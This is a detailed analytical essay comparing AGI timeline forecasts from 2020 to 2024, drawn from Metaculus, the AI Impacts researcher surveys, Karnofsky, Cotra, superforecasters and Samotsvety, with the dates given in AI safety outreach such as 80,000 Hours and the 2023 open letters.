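Comments on a forum post by Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, record that the Metaculus median fell to a low of 2032 in August 2020, was about the same that November, and had risen to 2047 by October 2021. The most likely reason for the fall is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020. One commenter wondered whether the rise reflected disappointment that no GPT-4 had followed, but nobody seems to have checked this.

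Another commenter on Leong's post pointed out that a median on such a platform can move without anyone changing their mind, because new people with different views join. This is a concern for 2020 and 2021, since the question still had only 284 forecasters in March 2022.

Metaculus opened its harder AGI question on 23 August 2020. The question's first median and initial number of forecasters are poorly documented. The earliest value The Decoder reports is mid-2057, from around the spring of 2022. The 2057 date is close to the researchers' date for HLMI and much later than the weak-AGI median.

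Outreach texts that quoted the weak-AGI question could therefore give dates 15 years apart, depending on the month they quoted it, while the date from the researcher surveys stayed near 2060.

### Karnofsky's "most important century"

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 post had announced Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk, published a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. He explicitly aimed to win the idea wider credibility. He reasoned that a well-known hypothesis attracts serious critics, so publicity would be useful even if the hypothesis was false.

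Karnofsky's argument centers on what he calls PASTA, transformative AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Research has always depended on a limited number of people. If machines could do the same work, and people could run as many as they could afford, discoveries might come fast enough to change the world beyond recognition within years. Misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with those of humans, could do enormous damage in the process. His case for the importance of this century depends on such AI being reasonably likely to arrive in it, so he had to estimate when it would.

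Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The 2036 figure was essentially his 2016 estimate. The later two were new, and the 2060 figure gave a median that could be compared with the researchers' own.

Karnofsky also showed what he based these figures on. The table compares his estimates with three of his sources, using his rounded figures. The last column, which he did not include, gives the 2016 survey's forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL), linearly interpolated between its published points.

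| By | Karnofsky, 2021 | 2016 survey, HLMI | Cotra's model, 2020 | Estimate from the field's history alone | 2016 survey, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | more than 10% | about 20% | more than 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 2060 | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% by 2055 | 13% | about 20% |
| 2100 | about 67% | about 70% | about 80% | 20% | about 35% |

Ajeya Cotra's model, in the fourth column, is usually known as *biological anchors*. She used estimates of how much computation a human brain performs as a guide to how large an AI model would have to be to do what people do. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train a model of that size, based on how training requirements usually grow with size. This depends heavily on the length of the tasks, because a model that gets feedback only after days of work learns much less from the same amount of computation than one that gets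 feedback after every word. Finally, she projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much more developers would be willing to spend, to estimate the year when they could afford the training.

Every input is very uncertain, so the model spreads its probability over many decades. It also estimates when training transformative AI would become affordable, rather than when it would be invented. A developer might have enough computing power but lack the right methods, or discover methods that need much less computing power. Karnofsky still gave the model a good deal of weight because it addressed the question directly, which he did not think the surveyed researchers had done.

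The estimate in the fifth column comes from another Open Philanthropy report. It is based only on how long people have been trying to build such AI, how much effort they have put in and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Karnofsky concluded from it that the field is young and growing quickly, so early success should not be too surprising. This estimate is also the obvious reason his figure for 2100 is lower than both the survey's and Cotra's, though he did not present his estimates as the output of a formula.

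Karnofsky's probabilities were up to ten percentage points lower than the HLMI forecast for 2036, the same for 2060 and a few points lower for 2100. His median was one year earlier than the survey's 2061, which is not a meaningful difference given how he rounded. A reader of the series would have come away with roughly the researchers' view of when advanced AI was likely, but a somewhat lower estimate of the chance that it would arrive soon.

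The survey was about HLMI, which is a different event from PASTA. Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that anything meeting the HLMI definition is at least as capable as PASTA, so the survey should if anything understate the probability of PASTA, though he did not think the difference very important. The logic is sound, since machines that can do every task can do scientific research. If the researchers were right about HLMI, the chance of transformative AI by 2060 should have been above 50%, and Karnofsky's estimate was on the low side. It is hard to tell how far above 50%, but possibly not much, because researchers in the 2019 survey still gave 2060 for a markedly easier milestone.

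Comparing Karnofsky's forecast with the FAOL forecast leads to the opposite conclusion. His probability was about the same for 2036 but about 30 percentage points higher for both later dates. He told readers that slightly different questions, which only a minority of respondents had answered, produced much later estimates. Leaving out the figures was defensible for a claim about what AI can do, but a reader who saw only "much later" would probably not have guessed that the alternative median was 2138.

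Karnofsky agreed with the survey but had doubts about it. He wrote that AI researchers did not seem to be thinking very hard about the question, and that building AI is different from forecasting it. He argued that relying on them alone would be like asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He thought there was no field of experts on transformative AI. He found this alarming in itself, and compared it to the early months of COVID-19, when there was evidence of a coming disaster but it did not fit the routines of the institutions that should have acted on it.

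Sceptics could reply that a claim this large needs more than the agreement of Karnofsky's colleagues. Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports he relied on, and it used them to decide where to spend its money. Karnofsky accepted that self-delusion and insularity were dangers. He said that he and his colleagues had spent years looking for fatal flaws, first by talking to AI researchers and economists and then by paying outside experts to review several of the reports. He thought that anyone who had looked as hard as was practical and found no such flaw should be willing to act without a consensus. Reviewers can catch errors in a report, but they can do little about a question that nobody knows how to answer. The survey was the only one of his main sources on the date of transformative AI that came from outside his circle.

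### What people working on AI safety expected

An outreach text can match surveys of AI researchers and still misrepresent what people working on AI safety believe. If they privately expected AGI in 2035, a public median of 2060 would have been a cautious figure chosen for outsiders rather than an honest average of their views. Two surveys of this group published in 2021 could have shown whether this was the case, but neither included a question about when AGI would arrive.

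Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, sent the first survey to people who worked on long-term AI topics at MIRI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university research groups, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 answers. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI, so the overall figure depends heavily on who replied.

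Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed a wider range of groups, including several that worked on AI policy or on catastrophic risks in general, and received 75 responses. One respondent recalled filling in the survey in August 2020. The median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe and a 5% chance that it would do so within the next 50 years.

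That last pair of figures is the closest either survey came to a date. If the risk arrives with the technology, respondents who placed about half of the risk within 50 years presumably saw a fair chance that the technology would take longer. This would fit a median arrival date around 2070. But the inference is shaky, because the two medians come from separate questions and a catastrophe could follow decades after the first AGI.

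Some anecdotal evidence suggests that people held back in public. One researcher who commented on Bensinger's results had noticed that he unintentionally gave lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off. Someone with this habit would understate his own beliefs in outreach, whatever the surveys of AI researchers showed.

*Forecasting thread AI timelines* appeared in August 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in AI safety write. It invited users to draw a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI, and 14 did. A follow-up post, *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, combined their forecasts, giving more weight to those that other users had voted for. The combined median was June 2047, 13 years before the researchers' date and Karnofsky's, and the most likely date was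 November 2033.

The gap between those two dates reflects the way many participants reasoned. Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, most likely between 2024 and 2037. Otherwise, he thought it would take fundamental breakthroughs, which might come at any time in the century or later. A forecast of this type has a peak in the near future and a long, low tail, so its median falls later than its peak.

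Fourteen volunteers cannot represent a whole field, especially when they could read one another's answers and popularity determined how much each answer counted. Their individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave some of the earliest dates, put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 39%, while the participant with whom he discussed a bet put it at 5%.

Some of this disagreement came from differing definitions, since the organisers had left "human-level AGI" undefined. Perez used the Metaculus criteria. Another participant took AGI to mean the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, which is close to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI, and gave a median of January 2079. A commenter on *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* quoted a date of 2093 from a Metaculus question about transformative economic growth, and added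 that it had just moved to 2189. These dates are all later than Karnofsky's 2060.

The participant who had said 2079 later moved to around 2060, partly because massive investment in AI now seemed more plausible. Another, who had also chosen to forecast transformative AI, eventually settled on about 2045. He thought Cotra's model left out how less advanced AI would speed up AI research, and that training on short tasks would probably be enough.

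## 2022: Metaculus dates fall while surveyed researchers stay near 2060

In early 2022, the sources an outreach writer was most likely to quote gave nearly the same date. The 2016 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, Karnofsky's essays gave about the same chance of transformative AI by 2060, and the median on the Metaculus AGI question was mid-2057. By the end of October, the Metaculus median had fallen to 2040, while a new survey of researchers gave 2059.

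### The fall on Metaculus

People who followed the two Metaculus questions noted enough values at the time to show how the medians fell.

| Date of reading | Weak-AGI median | AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Early April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 19 to 20 April 2022 | November 2032, then February 2032 | 2045 |
| 1 July 2022 | June 2030 (top forecasters only) | – |
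| 11 October 2022 | – | 2039 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |

The values for March are approximate, because The Decoder reported them a year later as the forecasts of "about a year ago". In early April, Leong recorded a six-year drop in the weak-AGI median. The blog New Savanna (2022) recorded a date of November 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April and 6 February 2032 early the next morning. The blog does not name the question, but it was almost certainly the weak-AGI one. A comment on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gives a median of 2045 for the AGI question on 20 April, with quartiles of 2032 and 2067.

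For the autumn, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recorded an AGI median of 2039 from 314 forecasters. The two values for 31 October come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

The July value comes from *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), a question Metaculus opened in July 2020 for users to predict what its best forecasters would think two years later. The AGI question did not exist yet, so this one presumably refers to the weak-AGI question. When it closed on 26 April 2022, its 81 participants had a median guess of May 2035 and a lower quartile of May 2031. The answer was June 2030. Their median guess was too late even though the weak-AGI median had already reached February 2032 a few days before the question closed. Many participants had probably not updated their forecasts for a long time, so their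 median may have included some very old ones.

### What caused the fall

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a newsletter column on forecasting, links the April drop to three new results: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Forecasters had cut the remaining time to AGI by half, and the column's author was not sure that the results justified such a large change, since they did not seem more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. Chinchilla is perhaps the strongest justification, because it suggested that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get better ones from the same amount of computation.

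DeepMind followed in May with Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Hadshar quotes a team of superforecasters who thought Gato had surprised many observers, including the Metaculus community. Gato was especially relevant to the weak-AGI question, which requires one system to do both language tasks and an Atari game. Some forecasters had doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system, and one of them moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 when Gato appeared. A change like this depends much more on how Metaculus worded the question than on how close human-level AI is.

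Some commenters on Leong's post suspected that much of the April drop was due to hype. About 60 people had recently joined the question, and one commenter attributed the influx to alarm on LessWrong and attention from a popular blog. He could not tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully or followed the crowd, particularly as they had no money at stake and early dates could signal membership of a group. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had brought earlier dates, but nobody answered with data.

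The question had 284 forecasters in March. If 60 more joined and all gave very early dates, the median would move to roughly the original group's 39th percentile. That could account for several years of the fall if the original forecasts were widely spread, but it could hardly account for the whole fall from 2042 to 2028, which continued for months.

People also disagreed about when the fall began. In a 2023 discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter said that dates on the AGI question had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped sharply. He placed the turning point in December 2021, which puzzled him because Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 all came later. Another suggested that the cause was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets language models to reason step by step and was starting to attract attention around then. A third thought the data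 too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. The weak-AGI median was already about five years earlier in March 2022 than in October 2021, which suggests that the fall started before the April results, though most of it came afterwards.

The same discussion shows how easy it is to read too much into such a trend. It included two straight lines fitted to the AGI forecasts, and both gave arrival dates that passed with the question still open. The line through all the forecasts fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and implied that AGI would arrive on 9 October 2025. A commenter on the post, Gabe M, used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards and got a line that fell by 16 years per year, which implied arrival on 31 October 2023.

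OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced most people to language models, on 30 November 2022. New Savanna checked Metaculus again on 9 December and concluded that ChatGPT had moved the date little, if at all. Almost all of the 2022 drop in the Metaculus date therefore came before ChatGPT's release.

### Researchers who had seen the same results

AI Impacts collected responses to its second survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, after the April results and Gato. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and received 738 responses, some partial, a 17% response rate. Nearly all the questions were the same as in 2016.

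The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI in about 37 years, or 2059. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, when the answer had been 45 years. Six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys, so the date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts' description is accurate but easy to misread. Hadshar reports that one team of superforecasters copied it into a list of reasons to expect advanced AI sooner.

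AI Impacts had not yet analysed the question about full automation of labour (FAOL), and warned that 2059 was probably early compared with what the survey as a whole would show. Grace and colleagues later gave 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, compared with 2138 for FAOL in 2016. Researchers had therefore moved their FAOL date 26 years later during six years of rapid progress, while their HLMI date barely changed. This makes it hard to argue that they had come to expect earlier dates.

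The surveyed researchers' views on safety changed more than their timeline forecasts. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%. Outreach writers could therefore accurately claim that researchers had become more supportive of safety work, but not that they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner.

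It is unclear how well the 738 respondents represent the field. Epoch AI notes that researchers who expect AI soon may be more inclined to answer surveys about it, which would make the average forecast too early. The average could also be too late if people who worry about AI are less likely to attend the leading conferences. Neither possibility explains why the Metaculus forecast moved so much while the researchers' forecast did not.

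### The superforecasters' tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament lasted four months and included 89 experts and the 80 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams over several stages. They could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others. Since nobody could yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting other skilled forecasters' predictions.

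Hadshar reports median AI timelines, but only some participants answered each question, and just nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI.

| Group | 50% date for advanced AI | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists | 2046 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that passes nearly the same tests as the Metaculus AGI question requires, but plays *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model car. Hadshar ranks this as the easier of the two milestones, yet the superforecasters' date for it was 20 years later than the Metaculus date for AGI.

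The other question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. It depends on one person's judgement instead of a list of tests, so a system that passed every test might still not count. The superforecasters evidently thought this standard was harder to meet. Drawing a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% probability by about 2077.

Teams' reasons for later dates included 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI, the possible need for new breakthroughs and a belief that Metaculus was biased towards early dates in its AI forecasts. Reasons for earlier dates included the recent models and the possibility that larger models alone would be enough. One team also quoted Karnofsky's estimates for 2036, 2060 and 2100 and called them "very thoughtful numbers", so an outreach claim helped to shape one of the benchmarks for such claims.

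After the discussions, the spread of dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI specialists. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the consensus, may have encouraged the superforecasters to converge, but they could also have persuaded one another with good arguments.

The forecasters' answers to the follow-up survey were not always consistent. About 26% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years. They also gave a higher chance of economic growth above 15% by 2070 than by 2100, which can't be right, since any such year before 2070 would also count by 2100. The median of 2060 came from a more careful process, but many of these forecasters seem not to have had a settled view of when AGI would arrive.

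### Samotsvety's two estimates and the 28% figure

In September, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of AGI at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. These figures were averages over 11 members, whose answers for the 20-year figure ranged from 10% to 70%. Some members had been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that strongly supports AI safety work, before they joined the group. Among the five who had not, the average for the 20-year figure was 26%. This suggests that the others' background raised the group's average, though five people are too few to be sure.

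Eight members forecast again on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Samotsvety (2023) gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with an average median year of 2041. The group described its previous estimates as "a bit lower", but its chance of AGI by late 2042 had risen from about a third to about a half in just over four months. It attributed the increase to more time spent thinking about the question, experience with the latest systems, Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI and less reliance on historical base rates.

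For this forecast, AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of the population for general knowledge who also had access to experts. Members were supposed to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its exact wording. The average was 2041, but six of the eight members gave median years between 2034 and 2039, while the other two gave 2050 and 2060.

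Other publications, including 80,000 Hours, give Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2030 as 28% rather than 31%. Both figures come from the same eight forecasts. The 31% is the plain average of the eight probabilities, which is 30.5% before rounding. David Atkinson explained the 28% in a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* by Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023). While updating Epoch AI's review, he fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight than a plain average to probabilities close to 0% or 100%. This gave 28% by 2030 and a median of 2043.

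Most of the difference must come from the curves, because Samotsvety also applied the geometric mean of odds directly to the eight answers and got 30%. A smooth curve need not pass through every probability a forecaster gave, so it can change the figure for a particular year. The 31% is therefore a more direct record of what the forecasters said, although a difference of three points among eight people hardly matters.

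### What outreach said in 2022

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published its longest and most detailed profile of AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), for readers who had spent some time on its website but knew little about effective altruism. The summary says that 80,000 Hours expects "substantial progress in AI in the next few decades" and that machines could potentially come to outperform humans in many, if not all, tasks. It calls AI a rapidly approaching technology but gives no year or probability for its arrival. It gives an overall guess of around 10% for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years. Hilton wrote that the profile mainly represented his own views, though his editor and 80,000 Hours' chief executive broadly agreed.

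Hilton later defended a claim in another 80,000 Hours article that many experts "now" thought current machine learning methods could lead to transformative AI. A reader objected that "now" implied, without evidence, that the number of such experts was growing. Hilton replied that the closest data were the three researcher surveys, in which the median expert gave roughly a one in four chance of human-level AI by 2036. He acknowledged that human-level AI might differ from transformative AI, that an early arrival would not show that current methods had produced it, and that no survey he could use was older than 2016. The surveys alone therefore could not show that opinion had changed. He had also relied on conversations with people in the field, and accepted that his choice of people might have biased the result. He thought the claim modest enough to leave without a source but conceded that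 it probably deserved a footnote.

A participant in the same discussion had noticed that the movement's timelines had become much shorter since 2016 while researchers' dates had hardly moved. The reply was that the surveys were too imprecise to establish a real difference. With a margin of ten years and ten percentage points, for example, they were compatible with anything from a 40% to a 60% chance of transformative AI between 2050 and 2070. This is a reasonable defence of a claim that differs from the surveys by a few years, but not of a median of 2040, which is outside even this generous range. If the surveys are that imprecise, agreement with them is also weak evidence for a timeline.

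In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. According to Epoch AI, she moved that date to 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI and partly because she thought it more likely that larger deep learning models would be enough to reach it. She presented the update as a personal forecast, not an appeal, but readers could reasonably take it as the view of someone whose employer funded AI safety work.

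Most people who called for urgency did not give such a definite median. In April, a reader asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what numbers people meant by "super-short" timelines, because those who were alarmed were not stating them. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a forum post from earlier that year, was an exception and put the chance of AGI within ten years at 10%.

### Scoring the claims

The table compares these claims, and Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, with the forecasts of 2022. The Metaculus figures are from April for the forum post and from October for the rest. The 80,000 Hours profile describes only a possibility, so its column shows each benchmark's probability for 2042 to 2052, with "a few decades" read as 20 to 30 years. Figures between published points are linear interpolations.

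| Benchmark and its 50% date | Forum post: 10% by 2032 | Cotra: 50% by 2040 | Karnofsky: about 50% by 2060 | Chance by 2042 to 2052 (80,000 Hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, HLMI: 2059 | behind by 5 points | ahead by 19 years | level | 29 to 42% |
| Researchers, FAOL: 2164 | – | ahead by 124 years | ahead by 104 years | under 50% |
| Metaculus weak-AGI: 2028 | behind by 40 points | behind by 12 years | behind by 32 years | over 50% |
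| Metaculus AGI: 2040 | behind by 15 points | level | behind by 20 years | 54 to 64% |
| Superforecasters, advanced AI: 2060 | ahead by over 5 points | ahead by 20 years | level | 18 to 36% |
| Samotsvety, September: after 2042 | behind by about 6 points | ahead by about 20 points | ahead by about 5 points | 32 to 39% |

Compared with Samotsvety's January estimate, Cotra's date would be level with the group's and Karnofsky's would be 19 years later. But that estimate came after ChatGPT, so it is a poor test of what people wrote the previous summer. Epoch AI's review also lists a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2030 for Karnofsky. That figure should not replace his own numbers, because Epoch AI fitted a curve to his estimates for 2060 and 2100 and ignored his estimate for 2036, which was only "more than 10%".

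In early 2022, Karnofsky's forecast was close to both the researchers' forecast and the one on the Metaculus AGI question. He had not changed it by October, when it was still close to the researchers' forecast but 20 years later than Metaculus's. A reader who trusted Metaculus could have called him complacent and would have found Cotra's date unremarkable, but one who trusted researchers or superforecasters could have accused her of exaggerating by about two decades.

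Either charge needs more than a benchmark to support it, because any median between 2040 and 2060 was later than the Metaculus AGI date and earlier than the superforecasters' date. A critic has to explain why one group deserves more trust. This was difficult in 2022, since Metaculus users and superforecasters both had good records on short-term questions, and nobody had a record on AGI. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five judgement-based forecasts, they gave Samotsvety 40%, Metaculus 23% and the researcher survey only 8%. Someone who thinks that people close to AI safety expect AGI too soon would probably reverse that order, and the weights don't show that this view is wrong.

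The 80,000 Hours profile is too vague about timing to be clearly overstated or understated. "Potentially" is modest for something that Metaculus forecasters considered more likely than not within 20 years, though "rapidly approaching" seems strong given that the superforecasters put the chance at 18% over the same period. A better criticism is that the profile's summary didn't show how much forecasters disagreed. When the profile came out on 29 August, the superforecasters' tournament was still running, but AI Impacts had already published its date of 2059, and the Metaculus forecast had moved to a much earlier date.

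In its revised profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (updated 28 March 2023), 80,000 Hours kept the summary's forecast of substantial progress "in the next few decades" but put it in the first person. It replaced the organisation's 10% estimate of existential risk with Hilton's own, around 1%, and explained that the median among staff was 15%.

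## 2023 to 2024: researchers bring their dates forward and public campaigns begin

Two open letters brought AI safety to a much wider public in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and soon after it released the more capable GPT-4. The latest published survey of AI researchers at the time gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2059. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again that October, and the date came forward to 2047, but it did not publish the results until January 2024, so anyone quoting the survey series in 2023 had only the 2059 date.

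### Two letters without a date

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described existing systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and raised the possibility that machines would eventually replace people, but they gave no year or probability for this.

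In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, the signatories call for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no date or probability either, so neither text can be compared with a forecast.

Signing the pause letter did not necessarily imply a short timeline. It would be odd to demand an immediate halt if dangerous AI were 50 years away, but the letter also mentions propaganda and the automation of jobs, and someone could sign it for those reasons without having any view on AGI. The later statement is compatible with almost any timeline, because a person who expects AGI in 2070 can still think preventing extinction deserves priority now.

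### Metaculus after ChatGPT

The Metaculus medians fell again in early 2023. At the end of 2024 they were close to their mid-2023 values.

| Date of reading | Weak-AGI median | AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| About 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| Between late March and 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | November 2031 |

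The dates for 24 March are rough because they come from the title of a forum post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and the date of its comments. The next row comes from an article in The Decoder that is undated but mentions Microsoft researchers' claim to have glimpsed AGI in GPT-4. A blog reposted it on 18 July 2023, so the readings can't be later than that.

The AGI median therefore came forward by about eight years between October 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanations, though New Savanna found little or no movement on Metaculus in the nine days after ChatGPT's release. Forecasters may have needed time to try it, or GPT-4 may have mattered more.

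The weak-AGI question had 747 forecasters when The Decoder looked at it and 1,581 on 2 March 2025, according to Metaculus, yet the median date became nine months later. This suggests that newcomers do not always bring the date forward, although some people had attributed the 2022 shift to earlier dates to an influx of excitable ones. On 2 March 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from September 2025 to May 2029.

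The journal version of the 2023 survey is misleading about the Metaculus median. Grace and colleagues list it as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, which suggests that forecasters changed their minds between those years. But the 2039 figure matches one that Epoch AI recorded in October 2022 for a review published in 2023. When researchers answered the survey in October 2023, the Metaculus median had already been close to 2031 for some months. The journal's figure would put the researchers' forecast eight years later than Metaculus's that autumn, but the difference was about 15 years.

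People already disagreed about whether Metaculus should be quoted. In the comments on the March forum post, Guy Raveh argued that its AGI forecasts were no more reliable than chance and that people should not defer to them. Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be worse. He regarded the forecasts as rough averages of what informed people think, and he thought it was useful to know how they had changed, even if they did not deserve deference. That is a sensible position for a reader, but a campaign page usually has no room for such qualifications beside a Metaculus date.

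### The survey of October 2023

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS and ICML. They found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in these six venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those whose addresses worked. A pilot had shown that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so the team offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

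Each person saw only some of the questions. The HLMI forecast combines 1,714 answers, and the forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) combines 774.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In about 14 months, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the 50% date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among respondents who had named years, and both were statistically significant. Recruiting from more venues does not explain the HLMI change, since people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost exactly the same date as everyone else.

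The 10% dates changed less and were slightly later than in 2016. An organisation that quoted the 10% year for HLMI would have given 2025 in 2016, which was nine years away, and 2027 after the 2023 survey, which was only four years away.

Respondents also gave dates for particular tasks, and these moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year. Compared with 2016, 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all the surveys had moved later. Tasks that people expect within a decade have less room to move than HLMI does, but the difference is still large. In 2019, researchers had brought many task dates forward and left human-level AI where it was. In 2023 they did nearly the reverse, so they seem to connect the two kinds of forecast only loosely.

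According to AI Impacts, respondents to its 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher 25 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. They also brought the date for an AI-written bestseller forward to about 2030.

Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at that rate without accelerating, the median estimate for the remaining distance would be 19 years, or about 2042, which is close to the 24 years given by the direct question about HLMI. This offers some support for a date in the 2040s, though success in each area separately would not necessarily produce a machine that can do everything.

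### Who answered

Since 85% of the people contacted did not reply, Grace and colleagues looked up the public profiles of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. This probably did not affect the HLMI date much, because neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on it.

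Where respondents had studied mattered more. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. That should reassure anyone who suspects that enthusiasts or alarmed researchers dominate these surveys, but it also means that the 2047 date mostly reflects the views of people who had not studied the question closely. Karnofsky had made the same complaint about the 2016 survey.

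### How far the respondents disagreed

The aggregate was 2047, but the distribution of raw answers that Adamczewski published shows that researchers did not agree on the 2040s. In each row of the table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the first figure, and 15% answered at or above the last.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
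| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

About one in seven of the respondents who named years thus put the 50% date for HLMI at 2030 or earlier, and another one in seven put it at 2073 or later. An outreach writer who said in 2023 that AGI was likely by 2030 would have agreed with many published AI researchers, but would have given a much earlier date than the typical one.

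The first two rows come from different groups of respondents, and their medians are inconsistent, as they were in 2016. When Grace and colleagues averaged the fitted curves for each group, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for those who had named years and 34 for those who had given probabilities. The published figure of 24 years lies between the two. Both groups' figures are below the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift towards earlier dates does not depend on how the question was asked, although its size might.

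Respondents disagreed even more about FAOL. Adamczewski found that one large cluster put the chance of it happening by 2080 or by 2100 near zero, while another put it near certainty, so the average reflects very few people's views. In his calculation, the averaged FAOL forecast passes 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers a summary that combines the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the median respondent instead of the average. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He has very little confidence that taking the median is better than averaging, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions. His summary is still a useful warning that different but defensible ways of summarizing the same answers can move the 50% date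 from 2047 to 2073.

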